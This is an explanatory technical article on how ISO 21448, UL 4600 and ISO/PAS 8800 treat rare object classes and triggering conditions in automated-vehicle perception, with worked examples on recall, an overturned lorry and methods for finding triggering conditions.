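# Rare object classes and triggering conditions in ISO 21448, UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800

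## The three standards and the problem of the average score

Automated vehicles find pedestrians, cars and signs with detectors trained on labelled examples, mostly camera images and laser scans. Nobody can fully describe how such a detector tells a pedestrian from a post, so manufacturers rely heavily on test results to argue that a vehicle is safe. Three documents guide that argument: ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and UL 4600, from UL Standards & Engagement, a non-profit American standards body. All three have to cover objects and conditions that are too rare to change a test score much.

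An average score can hide poor performance on a rare object class. An object class is a category that the perception system has to tell apart from others, such as pedestrian or stop sign. In a hypothetical test set of 10,000 objects, 9,900 belong to common classes and 100 are wheelchair users. If the detector finds 97% of the common objects and 40% of the wheelchair users, it finds 9,603 + 40 = 9,643 objects in total. Its overall recall, the share of real objects that it finds, is 96.4%, even though it misses 60 of the 100 wheelchair users.

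The overall figure hardly depends on those 100 people. Recall would be 96.0% if the detector missed all of them and 97.0% if it found them as reliably as everything else. A team that watches only this number gains more by raising recall for the common classes from 97% to 98% (99 extra detections) than by raising it for wheelchair users from 40% to 97% (57). Averaging by class instead of by object helps only a little, because nineteen classes at 97% and one at 40% still give a mean of about 94%. The overall figure can also hide poor recall in fog or low sun if few of the test images show those conditions. Any aggregate metric, meaning one score for all the classes and conditions of a test set, has this weakness.

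### The documents and their current editions

ISO 21448 was the first of the three standards to appear, in a provisional version in 2019. The current text, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), was published as a full International Standard in June 2022. It defines the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from a system that works as built but is not good enough for the situation. The standard applies to series-production road vehicles other than mopeds, wherever safety depends on complex sensors and algorithms that make the system aware of its surroundings. This includes emergency braking and all levels of driving automation from 1, where the system shares steering and speed control with the driver, to 5, where it drives everywhere by itself.

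A second edition of ISO 21448 is in preparation. The German standards body DIN dates the start of the revision to 14 October 2025 on its project page, *Road vehicles*. ISO's project entry, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, shows a working draft under study since 3 July 2026, with the 2022 scope statement unchanged. The 2022 edition remains in force.

UL 4600 dates from April 2020. The most recent edition is the third, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023). It came out in March 2023 and added driverless trucks to the scope, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The standard is written for products that operate without human supervision, so an emergency brake that backs up a human driver falls under ISO 21448 and largely outside UL 4600.

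UL 4600 regulates the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Phil Koopman, the standard's lead technical contributor, said in Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, "We're standardizing the safety case." The standard does not set a test that a vehicle must pass or prescribe any sensor.

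The voting draft of UL 4600 from 13 December 2019 (UL, 2019) is public and differs only in minor ways from the first edition, so it is good evidence of what the standard required in 2020. It is weaker evidence of what the current third edition requires, because the second edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022), revised the Section 8 requirements for sensors and object tracking, which bear directly on rare objects.

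ISO/PAS 8800 is the newest and least settled of the three. ISO published it in December 2024, under the title *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, as a publicly available specification, a type of document that ranks below a full International Standard. ISO 21448 began the same way. ISO/PAS 8800 applies to safety-related systems that use AI in series-production vehicles, and it concentrates on machine learning.

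ISO already plans to revise ISO/PAS 8800. Its catalogue lists the 2024 document, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, as "to be revised", and on 7 October 2026 ISO registered two projects for full standards under the number 8800. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will contain definitions and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* will contain general requirements that do not depend on the type of AI. Later parts are to refine these requirements for particular methods such as machine learning. A separate technical report, DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, has been under way since June 2026.

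### How they divide the work

An older series on functional safety, ISO 26262, underlies all three standards. It deals with faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed chip or a programming error. According to the introduction to ISO 21448, the older series assumes that the intended functionality is safe and addresses deviations from it. The detector in the calculation shows no such deviation. Its hardware works and its code runs as written, but it still misses most wheelchair users.

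ISO 21448 was written for that case. ISO acknowledges that such a weakness could be called a systematic fault, but the remedies are different enough to need their own standard. The overview table in the introduction explicitly assigns the insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms to ISO 21448.

ISO/PAS 8800 adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. For malfunctions, it tailors or extends clauses of ISO 26262. For insufficient performance, it extends ISO 21448 with a causal model of errors in AI systems and a method for deriving safety requirements from that model. The two parent standards still cover hazard analysis for the whole vehicle. ISO/PAS 8800 also covers some systems that ISO 21448 does not. For example, an engine controller that uses AI to optimise its own performance falls under ISO/PAS 8800 only, because it does not depend on perceiving the road.

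According to the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800, uses of AI vary so widely and the technology changes so fast that ISO cannot give detailed requirements for the process or product characteristics that would bring residual risk (the risk left after all safety measures) down to an acceptable level. A minimum recall for a rare class such as wheelchair users would be one such requirement. The specification instead offers principles for a project-specific assurance argument, so the developer has to set the minimum and defend it.

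*Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by a principal contributor to the standard's text, describes UL 4600 as an umbrella framework into which standards such as ISO 26262 fit, though it does not require any particular one. A developer may do the detailed work under ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 and present the results in a safety case that follows UL 4600. A developer who uses neither still has to show that the safety case addresses the same issues.

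### From insufficiency to hazardous behaviour

In ISO 21448, the chain of causes leading to harm from a fault-free system starts with a functional insufficiency. This is either a gap in the specification or a limit of technical capability (a "performance insufficiency"). It can lie dormant for years before a triggering condition activates it. A triggering condition is a specific condition of a scenario that starts a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. If the insufficiency is in one element, such as a detector, the immediate result is an "output insufficiency", which contributes, alone or with others, to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle.

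For example, the insufficiency could be that a camera detector's training images contained few seated figures, and the triggering condition could be a wheelchair user crossing the road at dusk. The detector misses the wheelchair user, so the planning software maintains the vehicle's speed instead of braking.

If a laser scanner reports an obstacle at the same spot and the vehicle stops, there is no hazardous behaviour, even though the camera detector has failed in the same way. ISO calls the camera's weakness in this case a multiple-point functional insufficiency, meaning one that causes harm only in combination with a weakness in another element. Neither a recall of 40% in one detector nor an overall figure of 96.4% therefore shows whether the vehicle is safe, because that depends on how the rest of the system responds when the detector misses an object.

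*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) points out that the definitions in ISO 21448 are circular. "Hazard", "triggering condition" and "functional insufficiency" all depend on the term "hazardous behaviour". The vocabulary clause does not define that term, and the only definition one can piece together from the standard depends on the other three. This matters in practice because a developer cannot decide whether dusk is a triggering condition without first deciding how late the vehicle may brake before its behaviour counts as hazardous. A note to the definition of "acceptance criterion" mentions physical parameters that could set this limit, but the developer has to choose them.

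In the opening example, wheelchair users are 1% of the objects but 17% of the misses, and the detector is twenty times as likely to miss one of them as to miss a common object. Because such objects are rare, one could argue that missing them adds little to the total risk. ISO 21448 gives this argument some support, since it adopts ISO 26262's definition of risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. But arithmetic alone cannot show whether the disparity is tolerable. The same vocabulary defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts", which does not settle whether a small total can excuse a large risk to one group.

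ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the developers have identified them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. The wheelchair example can fall into any of the four resulting areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: a wheelchair user crosses in daylight, and tests show that the vehicle brakes in time | Area 2: the same crossing at dusk, where tests show that it sometimes does not |
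| **Unknown** | Area 4: a dog pulls the wheelchair; nobody has thought of this, and the vehicle would brake | Area 3: a large umbrella hides the wheelchair user; nobody has thought of this either, and the vehicle would not brake |

According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), the aim in areas 2 and 3 is to make hazardous behaviour less probable, and for area 3 the standard ties this to an acceptance criterion and an adequate verification and validation strategy. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) emphasises area 3 and describes the whole method as shrinking it until no unreasonable risk remains. However, *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) found no method or metric in ISO 21448 for determining how many hazardous scenarios there are or how often they occur. A score on a fixed test set is little help in estimating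 the size of area 3, since it reflects that area only if the data happen to include an unforeseen case.

### Two ways in for a rare object

This analysis can include a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume in either of two ways, and which one applies determines where the repair has to start.

Suppose the specification lists "pedestrian" as a class and describes people by their heads and limbs, but a person wears a costume that hides both. Nobody has decided whether such a figure counts as a pedestrian, so the people who label the training images skip it, and the detector cannot learn it. This is a gap in the specification. ISO gives another example, an uncommon road sign that the specification omits and that the system therefore cannot process appropriately. Developers fix such a gap by first adding a class to the specification or widening the definition of an existing one, and then working on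 the data.

Now suppose that the specification counts people in costume as pedestrians and the labels follow it. The detector finds 97% of all pedestrians but hardly any of those dressed as dinosaurs. The list of classes is fine in this case, and the problem is the detector's performance. The costume is a triggering condition for an error in a class that the detector otherwise handles well. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) treats missed objects this way, and includes in the triggering condition both the object itself and anything else that contributed to the miss, such as bad weather or the object's unusual appearance. More training images, a second type of sensor or a narrower operational design domain (ODD) might help. The ODD is the set of roads, weather, traffic and other conditions for which the developer designs the system, and a robotaxi's ODD could exclude carnival processions.

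The two routes overlap, because under ISO's definitions a gap in the specification also needs a triggering condition before it does harm. On the road, the costumed pedestrian is that condition in both cases, and the routes differ in what the costume activates.

Whether the specification includes costumes also affects the test score. If it does, each pedestrian in a dinosaur costume that the detector overlooks counts as one miss among thousands of pedestrians. If it does not, the miss may not count at all. A test set that uses the same list of classes as the training data has no label for the person in the costume, so no miss is recorded, and recall can reach 100% while the vehicle drives towards a person it has not detected. Separate scores for each class would reveal the problem with wheelchair users in the opening example, but not the failure to detect people who have no label.

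A triggering condition also does not have to involve a rare object. In ISO's example for the definition, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes an ordinary road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard. Recall does not reflect that kind of error, because the detector has not missed an object.

### How binding the wording is

How much of this a developer must do depends on the wording. ISO drafts its documents under the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 2, in which "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Notes and examples can explain a requirement but cannot add one, and informative annexes give guidance. The uncommon road sign is an example, so it shows what the committee had in mind, but leaving uncommon road signs out of the tests does not by itself make a developer non-conformant.

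About two thirds of ISO 21448 is guidance that sets no requirements. Its clauses end on page 57, and its four annexes, which ISO marks as informative, fill pages 58 to 178. ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on conformity, Clause 5, and eight informative annexes, including Annex H, which lists typical performance metrics for machine learning.

A developer may want to argue that a risk is low because the vehicle seldom meets the scenario in question. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* reports that, under ISO 21448, a developer who makes this argument shall take into account the statistical dependence between being in a scenario and meeting a triggering condition. Suppose, using invented figures, that a vehicle spends 2% of its driving time on dark residential streets with people crossing, and that someone in costume is nearby for 0.1% of its driving time.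 If the two were independent, they would coincide for 0.002% of the time. But people wear costumes on Halloween evenings, in residential streets. If half of all costume encounters happen in this scenario, the figure is 0.05%, 25 times as high. If the paper describes the clause correctly, a developer who simply multiplied the two averages would have broken a requirement.

UL 4600 is graded more finely. Each clause states a requirement, followed by a list of prompt elements that the safety case has to consider. According to Mobility Engineering Technology, every prompt is graded mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. The subjects range from lightning striking a moving vehicle to black tyre treads on fresh black asphalt, the sort of object that a test set will probably not contain.

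UL describes the requirements of the third edition as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case. It calls the lists of prompts non-exhaustive and expects design teams to add whatever else their own vehicle and ODD require. Teams may also leave things out. Koopman told Mobility Engineering Technology that people who complain about the standard's length misunderstand it: "you only have to do the stuff that matters." The developer selects what matters, and an independent assessor, who may work for the same company, must then approve the selection.

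## Finding triggering conditions under ISO 21448

Engineers have to think of a condition, such as wheelchair users at dusk, before they can test a camera on it. ISO 21448 covers this step in Clause 7, "Identification and evaluation of potential functional insufficiencies and potential triggering conditions", which fills about seven pages of the 2022 edition. The full text is only available for purchase, but ISO's free preview contains the headings, and several research groups have described the content in their papers.

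Because ISO 21448 refers to "potential" triggering conditions, a team can list an overturned lorry before anyone has shown that the camera misses one. The published title of Clause 7 applies the word to both functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions, while the title in the draft that ISO circulated in January 2021 applied it only to insufficiencies. A functional insufficiency leads to hazardous behaviour by definition, so a note in that draft allows the term "potential functional insufficiency" for a weakness whose effect nobody has established yet.

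### What the clause requires

The search for triggering conditions starts from the results of Clauses 5 and 6. Clause 5 covers the specification and design of the system, including its performance insufficiencies and possible countermeasures. Clause 6 covers the hazards at vehicle level, their risk and the acceptance criteria. For a motorway pilot, a system that drives by itself on motorways, one such hazard would be driving into a stationary obstacle. In Clause 7, the team works out what might lead the system to do that.

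Clause 7.3 has separate headings for planning algorithms, for sensors and actuators, and for misuse. A planner can fail even when perception is perfect, for example if it has no manoeuvre for a wreck that blocks every lane and keeps searching for a gap. Triggering conditions for sensors and actuators include glare, dirt on a lens and braking on ice. No heading is specific to the recognition software between sensor and planner, although ISO includes "the inability of the function to correctly perceive the environment" among the causes of hazardous behaviour and calls these causes particularly relevant to machine learning. A team with a learned detector has to add it to the analysis, most obviously to the part on sensors.

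The 2021 draft distinguishes direct from indirect misuse. Direct misuse can itself lead to hazardous behaviour, as when a driver believes a function is active when it is off. Indirect misuse leaves the driver unable to control hazardous behaviour when it occurs. For example, a driver who stops watching the road while a Level 2 system steers and brakes is no longer a backup when the camera misses a rare object. The draft covers only reasonably foreseeable misuse and excludes deliberate abuse, such as fixing a dummy hand to the steering wheel to fool the grip sensor.

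Under Clause 7.4, the team estimates whether the system responds acceptably to the triggering conditions. Average recall cannot show this. If the response is unacceptable, the options in Clause 8 include modifying the system, restricting its function and handing authority to the driver. The team then updates the specification, which changes the starting point of the search for triggering conditions.

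Clause 7 ends with its work products, the documents that record the results. ISO's introduction gives the deliberate injection of potential triggering conditions as an example of a verification measure, and testers need these records to know which conditions to inject.

In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) read the clause as a mandate to identify and analyse functional gaps and the conditions that trigger them. In *An Ontology-based Method to Identify Triggering Conditions for Perception Insufficiency*, Xing, Jia and colleagues (2022), citing the provisional 2019 version of the standard, also treat the analysis as required, but they found no specific approach for carrying it out.

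*Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch et al., 2023) reports that the standard offers a non-exhaustive list of scenario factors as a starting point, along with techniques such as cause tree analysis, which reasons backwards from an effect to its causes. Annex B of the January 2021 draft has an example of how to construct scenario factors, followed by examples of adapted safety analyses. In the 2022 edition, Annex B is about 30 pages long, more than four times the length of the clause. It is informative, so a team can conform without using it if it searches and judges by other means. The annex's factors are only examples, so copying them does not produce a complete list.

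### An overturned lorry, from both directions

Suppose a lorry lies on its side across a motorway, its white roof facing an approaching car that has a motorway pilot and a front camera. Engineers can identify this scenario by working forwards from causes or backwards from effects.

Engineers can start from a known weakness. For example, they may know that their detector recognises lorries mainly by the rear view, a tall rectangle with tail lights and wheels on the ground. They then ask what could take those features away. A lorry on its side has none of them in the expected place. The same question leads to a jackknifed trailer and to a car transporter whose last car faces backwards. This approach keeps the search close to the actual system, but it finds no triggering conditions for unknown weaknesses.

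Engineers can also start from the condition and look for possible failures. For example, they can take "overturned lorry" from a list of things that happen on motorways and follow it through the system stage by stage. Xing and colleagues provide a useful format for this, which specifies a triggering source, the stage of perception it affects, and the effect. They apply it to the fatal crash of a Tesla in 2016. The source was a white tractor-trailer against a brightly lit sky, the affected stage was image feature extraction, and the effect was a missed object.

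For the overturned lorry, the first stage works well because the camera has plenty of light and delivers a sharp image. At feature extraction, the white roof may merge with a pale sky. At classification, the outline may be clear but match no class, or match "building". At tracking, the detector may find the lorry in one frame and miss it in the next, so that the planner discards it as noise. Each of these is a potential functional insufficiency, and some may be new to the team. If tests confirm that the roof merges with the sky, the engineers can then search for other objects that expose the same weakness, which might include white caravans and pale tarpaulins. Searching from object to weakness works only if somebody has put the lorry on the list.

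The judgement under 7.4 depends on the whole vehicle. In an invented example, the detector recognises the lorry from 60 m away, and the car reacts after half a second and brakes at 6 m/s². From 100 km/h, the car travels 14 m before braking and needs another 64 m to stop, so it hits the lorry at about 53 km/h. From 50 km/h, it stops within 23 m. Late detection that is harmless in a slow shuttle could therefore be fatal in a motorway pilot. A developer could train the detector on overturned vehicles, add a second type of sensor, or cap the speed at about 86 km/h, from which the car could just stop within 60 m. None of these measures would noticeably change the overall recall.

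### Analysing the system

Many teams search for triggering conditions with system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which appears in the annex of the 2021 draft and in the research literature. Analysts draw the system as controllers and the commands they give. For each command, they ask when giving it, withholding it or mistiming it would be dangerous, and then look for causes. In the lorry example, the dangerous case is "the planner does not command braking although something blocks the lane", and one cause is that perception reports a free lane.

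Adee and colleagues report that the standard favours exploratory techniques such as STPA when developers do not understand well enough how the system interacts with its surroundings. They object that STPA cannot quantify those interactions. Czarnecki (2026), in *Systematizing the Unusual*, points out a limitation that matters more for rare objects: STPA concentrates on control actions and system behaviour and does not search the road environment comprehensively. It reliably leads analysts to "perception misses an obstacle", but they still have to think of the specific obstacle, such as a lorry, themselves.

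Xing and colleagues address that problem with two ontologies, which are structured vocabularies of things and their properties. One covers triggering sources: objects the vehicle must deal with, such as pedestrians and vehicles; disturbing things it should ignore, such as leaves; and changes to the whole environment, such as rain. The other covers the stages of perception in cameras and lidars (laser scanners). The analyst combines the two in a matrix, assumes the worst plausible value of each property, and estimates how badly it would affect each stage. For example, an extremely dark surface on a movable obstacle weakens the signal reflected to a lidar, so "a carton made of low-reflective material" is a potential triggering condition.

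They applied the method to their own automated road sweeper, a slow vehicle for parks and campuses. It had one front camera to recognise people and two lidars to find kerbs and obstacles, and it did not combine their data. From seven triggering sources the team derived 87 triggering conditions, and they tested 20 of these on a campus road with real objects. Fifteen changed the vehicle's behaviour:

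| What happened | Conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Near collision, prevented by the safety driver | 2 | Water droplets on the lidar |
| Risky behaviour after a wrong classification | 6 | A person squatting at the roadside |
| Hesitant braking for a pedestrian | 5 | An umbrella hiding a pedestrian's head |
| Unintended behaviour without danger | 2 | A billboard with a picture of a person |

The six classification errors show how a perception error becomes hazardous behaviour. When the camera failed to recognise a person, the lidar still detected something, but the software treated it as a static obstacle. The sweeper then steered around the person instead of stopping and waiting, even though the person might have started walking. The hit rate of 15 in 20 is weak evidence about the other 67 conditions, because the team chose 20 that they considered typical. Still, the tests found eight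 ways to make a working vehicle behave dangerously, most of them involving ordinary things such as fallen leaves or traffic barrels.

### Working back from data and recordings

Adee and colleagues used failures in recorded data to find conditions that the experts had overlooked. They used a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which factors influence the probability of others. Their first version linked objects that a lidar system missed to six conditions: occlusion, truncation (part of an object lies outside the field of view), reflection, road condition, illumination and weather. They estimated the probabilities from 80% of their data, which came mostly from European motorways, and used the rest to test whether the network explained the misses.

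The test gives each object in the test data a p-value, which is the share of training examples with an outcome at least as improbable under the network. If the network is right, about 5% of objects should have a p-value below 0.05. A larger share in a scene needs an explanation, so experts examined the scenes flagged this way. In 29 of the scenes flagged for missed objects, they found nothing new and attributed the result to chance, and in 33 they suspected a condition that the network lacked. The team then added some of the suspected conditions to the network and counted the flagged scenes again. A drop means the new condition helps to explain the misses.

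| Suspected condition | Scenes | Change in flagged scenes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic density | 20 | −24.5% | Accepted |
| Vehicle activity (parked, stopped, moving) | 11 | +29.0% | Rejected |
| Motorway or city | 7 | −4.2% | Inconclusive |
| Vehicle dimensions | 20 | Not tested | None |
| Cars loaded on a trailer | 5 | Not tested | None |

The method rejected vehicle activity as an explanation even though the experts had found it plausible, which counts in the method's favour. The comparison of motorways and cities failed because only 863 data points came from cities, against 199,645 from motorways. The row about trailers matters most for rare objects. The experts noticed that the lidar had trouble with cars on a trailer, but they could not check this because nobody had labelled such loads. They probably could not have checked an overturned lorry either, even if the recordings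 had contained one.

Fleet recordings seldom contain rare triggering conditions, so Czarnecki turned to videos posted online. Drivers share what surprises them, so dashcam sites have many events that research datasets lack. The method pairs guidewords such as "unsecured", "exploding" or "overturning" with the elements of a road ontology. For instance, "exploding" and "manhole" give "exploding manhole", and New York's fire department had nearly 4,000 dispatches for manhole explosions between 2009 and 2018. Czarnecki then looked for recordings of each condition and added any other conditions that appeared in them.

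The catalogue now contains 347 hazardous conditions, with 893 videos and 344 images, mostly from the United States and Canada. It includes vehicle rollovers, overturned vehicles that are still sliding, and costumed pedestrians. Only about a hundred of the conditions came from the first pass with guidewords, even though GPT-4 and GPT-5 helped to generate candidates. The rest came from the recordings. This is the best available evidence that reasoning from a list of road elements is not enough to find hazardous conditions.

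The number of videos of an event does not measure how common it is, because some events are much easier to film than others. Any driver would have to respond to the hazardous conditions in this catalogue, but a hazardous condition becomes a triggering condition only for a system that responds badly, so each entry still has to go through the stage-by-stage analysis. The catalogue also draws mainly on human driving, so it will contain few conditions that confuse only machines.

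### Letting AI agents search

Hodge and colleagues automated the search for triggering conditions in October 2026 with two language models on a laptop. One model writes a scenario and the other criticises it. After a revision, a simulator runs the scenario 50 times. The system under test fails the scenario if it has 45 or fewer successful runs, has more than 24 collisions, or reaches fewer than three quarters of the targets on average. If it fails, the first model writes variations on the scenario. Otherwise, the first model tries something different.

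Hodge and colleagues tested a simulated robot that had to visit numbered tiles in a round room without hitting obstacles. They compared 512 scenarios from the agents with 512 from each of two random generators, and ran each scenario 50 times, for 25,600 runs per method. The robot completed about four in five runs in the random scenarios, but it completed fewer in the agents' scenarios and collided more often. In one of the worst, a dense cluster of obstacles near the starting point led to 89 collisions in 50 runs. The random scenarios covered the room more evenly, and Hodge and colleagues recommend using both kinds of scenario.

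Some of the extra failures the agents found may come from fuller rooms rather than from the agents' skill. The agents usually chose the maximum of 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, and sometimes exceeded the obstacle limit, whereas the random generators varied the numbers. The experiment also differs from the lorry problem, because the agents changed the number, size and position of static obstacles but not their appearance. They could generate an overturned lorry only if the scenario format had a way to describe one.

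It is hard to say which of these methods a developer should prefer. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) compared the methods in 51 papers, selected from 1,014 search results. STPA requires detailed data on insufficiencies and scenarios, as well as experts who can model control structures. Bayesian networks require extensive data and perform poorly when the data are incomplete. The review found no unified criteria for evaluating measures under ISO 21448, so there is no agreed way to tell whether a list of 347 conditions is better than a list of 87.

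### How the search goes wrong

Lists of triggering conditions often fail by covering plenty of weather and lighting but hardly any objects. The six conditions in the first network of Adee and colleagues describe the weather, the road, the light and how much of an object is visible, but not what kind of object it is. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024), a review of the field, illustrates how triggering conditions combine with an example that has rain of at least 20 mm/h, a curve radius of at most 100 m, a speed of at least 100 km/h and a hard-braking vehicle further ahead, which could be any car. This combination is also barely drivable, because taking a 100 m curve at 100 km/h produces a sideways acceleration of about 0.8 g, more than most tyres can hold on a wet road. The review does, however, mention that unusual markings and temporary signs at roadworks may challenge perception.

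The sweeper tests suggest that objects deserve at least as much attention as weather. Six of the 20 conditions concerned light, or rain and leaves on a sensor, and four of those had an effect. The other 14 concerned the shape, material or concealment of people and things, and 11 of those had an effect. Weather is still attractive to test because it applies to every vehicle and datasets often have labels for it. Adee and colleagues chose which suspected triggering conditions to test partly by which labels they had.

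Another mistake is to reuse a list made for a different vehicle. The sweeper's lidar had only 16 beams and was mounted low to detect kerbs, so it missed a thin rod that stuck out into the road higher up. With a different lidar or mounting position, that condition might disappear and others would appear. The list also contains no lorries, because the team selected triggering sources for a campus, so a motorway team that reused all 87 conditions would still have a large gap. Even on the same vehicle, a new sensor or a retrained detector can make an old list obsolete.

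None of these research groups reports that the standard contains a rule for when to stop searching for triggering conditions, and none has found a satisfactory one. Adee and colleagues consider a threshold for the number of unexplained scenes, but concede that a network could pass it and still lack an important cause. Hodge and colleagues have no absolute measure of coverage, and Czarnecki calls the catalogue inherently open-ended. Stopping when a method yields nothing new is unsafe, because a team that had stopped after the guidewords would have had less than a third of Czarnecki's conditions. Combinations make it harder still to know when to stop, since 347 conditions form about 60,000 pairs and nearly seven million triples.

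Developers therefore have to prioritise, and may drop a rare object they have already identified. Xing and colleagues assign each condition to one of four probability classes and one of four criticality classes. Many rare events have no statistics, so an expert has to guess the probability class. If the expert puts overturned lorries in the lowest class, developers may never test for them on a track. Overturned lorries then remain a known scenario that nobody has evaluated. This is a different problem from scenarios that the search misses altogether, which Clause 11 addresses.

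### The case against a fixed list

The best defence of ISO's decision not to prescribe the conditions is that any such list would be wrong for most systems, even though it could avoid some of these failures. ISO 21448 applies both to emergency brakes and to vehicles that drive themselves everywhere. Seven of the 20 conditions in the sweeper tests concerned only the lidar, and testing them would be wasted effort for a vehicle without one. Conditions also vary by region. According to Czarnecki, passengers on a vehicle's roof may be fairly ordinary in some South-East Asian and African regions, but they are an edge case in Europe and North America. A fixed list would also become outdated as new kinds of vehicles and behaviour appear on the road. And developers who had to pass a known list would have a reason to train for it.

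These are good arguments against a closed list, but weaker ones against a short list of conditions that every developer has to consider and may reject only with reasons. The prompt lists in UL 4600 work roughly this way. Such a list need not depend on the sensors. Czarnecki proposes the legal standard of the "reasonable person" as a guide. If a condition is reasonably foreseeable and a skilful, alert driver could handle it, an automated vehicle should handle it at least as safely. Under that test, an overturned lorry belongs on the list for every motorway pilot, whatever its sensors.

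## Deciding which objects the system must recognise under UL 4600

UL 4600 contains long lists of things to consider, so developers who follow it do not have to think of every rare object themselves. They use these lists, among other things, to decide on the perception ontology, which lists the types of objects and events, with their attributes, that they expect the perception system to represent. If the ontology omits mobility scooters, their riders are in the same position as the pedestrian in the dinosaur costume.

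### How a clause works

Each clause states a requirement, a claim that the safety case must support with arguments and evidence. Graded prompt elements follow the requirement, and examples and notes explain them. Mobility Engineering Technology describes most of the 281-page first edition as a long list of principles, processes, conditions, risks and pitfalls (mistakes a team could easily make).

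Each prompt in UL 4600 has its own number. For example, *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* cites prompt 6.1.1.3.a, which highly recommends adding up all the risks of the "item". The item is the vehicle plus anything else that helps control it, such as a cloud service that plans routes.

According to UL's description of the first edition, UL 4600 mandates no overall design process and lets developers list hazards by any reasonable method. It does require certain documents, including a hazard log. A team could therefore record in the log the triggering conditions it found under Clause 7 of ISO 21448. UL 4600 also does not set an acceptable level of risk, as UL Standards & Engagement said when the standard came out.

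### Leaving a prompt aside

The scope of the third edition (UL, 2023) requires developers to consider all prompt elements and argue that the risk is acceptable despite them. The vehicle does not have to provide full service in every situation. A robotaxi that meets a herd of cows may stop and wait, as long as the safety case shows that stopping there is safe enough.

Developers may also exclude a problem from the ODD, but they have to argue that the exclusion does not create an unacceptable risk. In one of UL's examples, the ODD excludes unpaved roads without lane markings. The developer argues that maps and geofencing keep the vehicle off such roads, and that the system quickly identifies paved roads that have temporarily lost their markings during resurfacing. In another, the ODD excludes snow. The safety case still has to cover snow that nobody forecast, so the developer argues that the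 vehicle can end its trip by stopping in its lane, and presents evidence that snow is rare enough in that location for the extra risk from these stops to be acceptable.

In the snow example, the developer first argues that the vehicle can stop in a live lane in snow, then uses rarity to justify that awkward response. Applied to rare objects, the same reasoning could let a developer accept a vehicle that brakes too early for mobility scooters because it seldom meets one, but not a vehicle that fails to detect them.

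Excluding mobility scooters from the ODD would save a robotaxi developer very little work. The developer can exclude unpaved roads by using a map to route the vehicle around them, but scooter riders could appear on any city street the vehicle uses. The vehicle would still have to detect a rider and respond safely, which is most of what it would have to do if scooters were in the ODD.

Some prompts do not apply to a given system. For example, a delivery vehicle without seats needs no argument about how passengers get out. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, last updated in 2021, confirms that developers may leave such topics unaddressed. The 2023 scope requires them to consider every prompt, but a single line explaining why a prompt is irrelevant can be enough. The names of the grades imply that a developer needs a better reason to set aside a mandatory prompt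 than a recommended one.

### What Section 8 requires of perception

Sections 8.3 to 8.5 cover sensing, perception and machine learning. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) examined these sections in the voting draft of December 2019 and found that the draft contains detailed claims on all three subjects but does not prescribe how to test perception.

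Clause 8.4.1 contains the claim that perception provides acceptable functional performance. Developers have to support it with at least a false negative rate and a false positive rate, and they may add "other relevant metrics". A false negative is an object the system misses, and a false positive is a ghost object, which the system reports although nothing is there.

A developer can meet this minimum with rates averaged over all objects. In the opening example, the overall false negative rate would be 3.6%. Hoss and colleagues do not mention any requirement to calculate the rates separately for each object type. The best reason to do so is the wording of the claim, because an overall rate of 3.6% is no evidence that performance is acceptable for wheelchair users.

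False negative and false positive rates can also hide classification errors. Hoss and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about an object's existence, its state (such as its speed) and its class, and they explain false negatives and false positives in terms of existence. Suppose a detector finds a mobility scooter but classifies it as a parked car. Because the detected object is real, a test that counts only existence errors records a success, even though the planner will now predict that the scooter will stay where it is.

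Common benchmarks count this case differently. *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving* (Mori, Brown and Peters, 2023) explains that mean average precision, a widely used score for detectors, matches a detection to an object only if the class is correct. A scooter classified as a car therefore counts as both a missed scooter and a false detection of a car. Two developers using different rules could report different error rates for identical detectors, so developers have to state in the safety case which rule they use.

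The ODD determines which objects belong in the ontology, and the examples in the third edition's scope go well beyond ordinary traffic. In one, a vehicle has to park among cows and hay bales in a farm field with no lane markings. In another, a crowd has spilled into the street at a fire, with hoses on the ground, burning debris falling and injured people calling for driverless taxis to take them to hospital. UL does not assume a structured environment by default, so if a vehicle needs lanes and working traffic lights, its safety case has to rule out operation without them.

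Fratrik and Nneji (2020) presented UL 4600 to a mining safety group. They were from Edge Case Research, where Koopman worked when he led the drafting of the standard. Their slides on abnormal conditions list pedestrians, "light mobility" and emergency responders as road users to consider. A mobility scooter fits best under light mobility, although its rider has more in common with a wheelchair user than with someone on an electric kick scooter.

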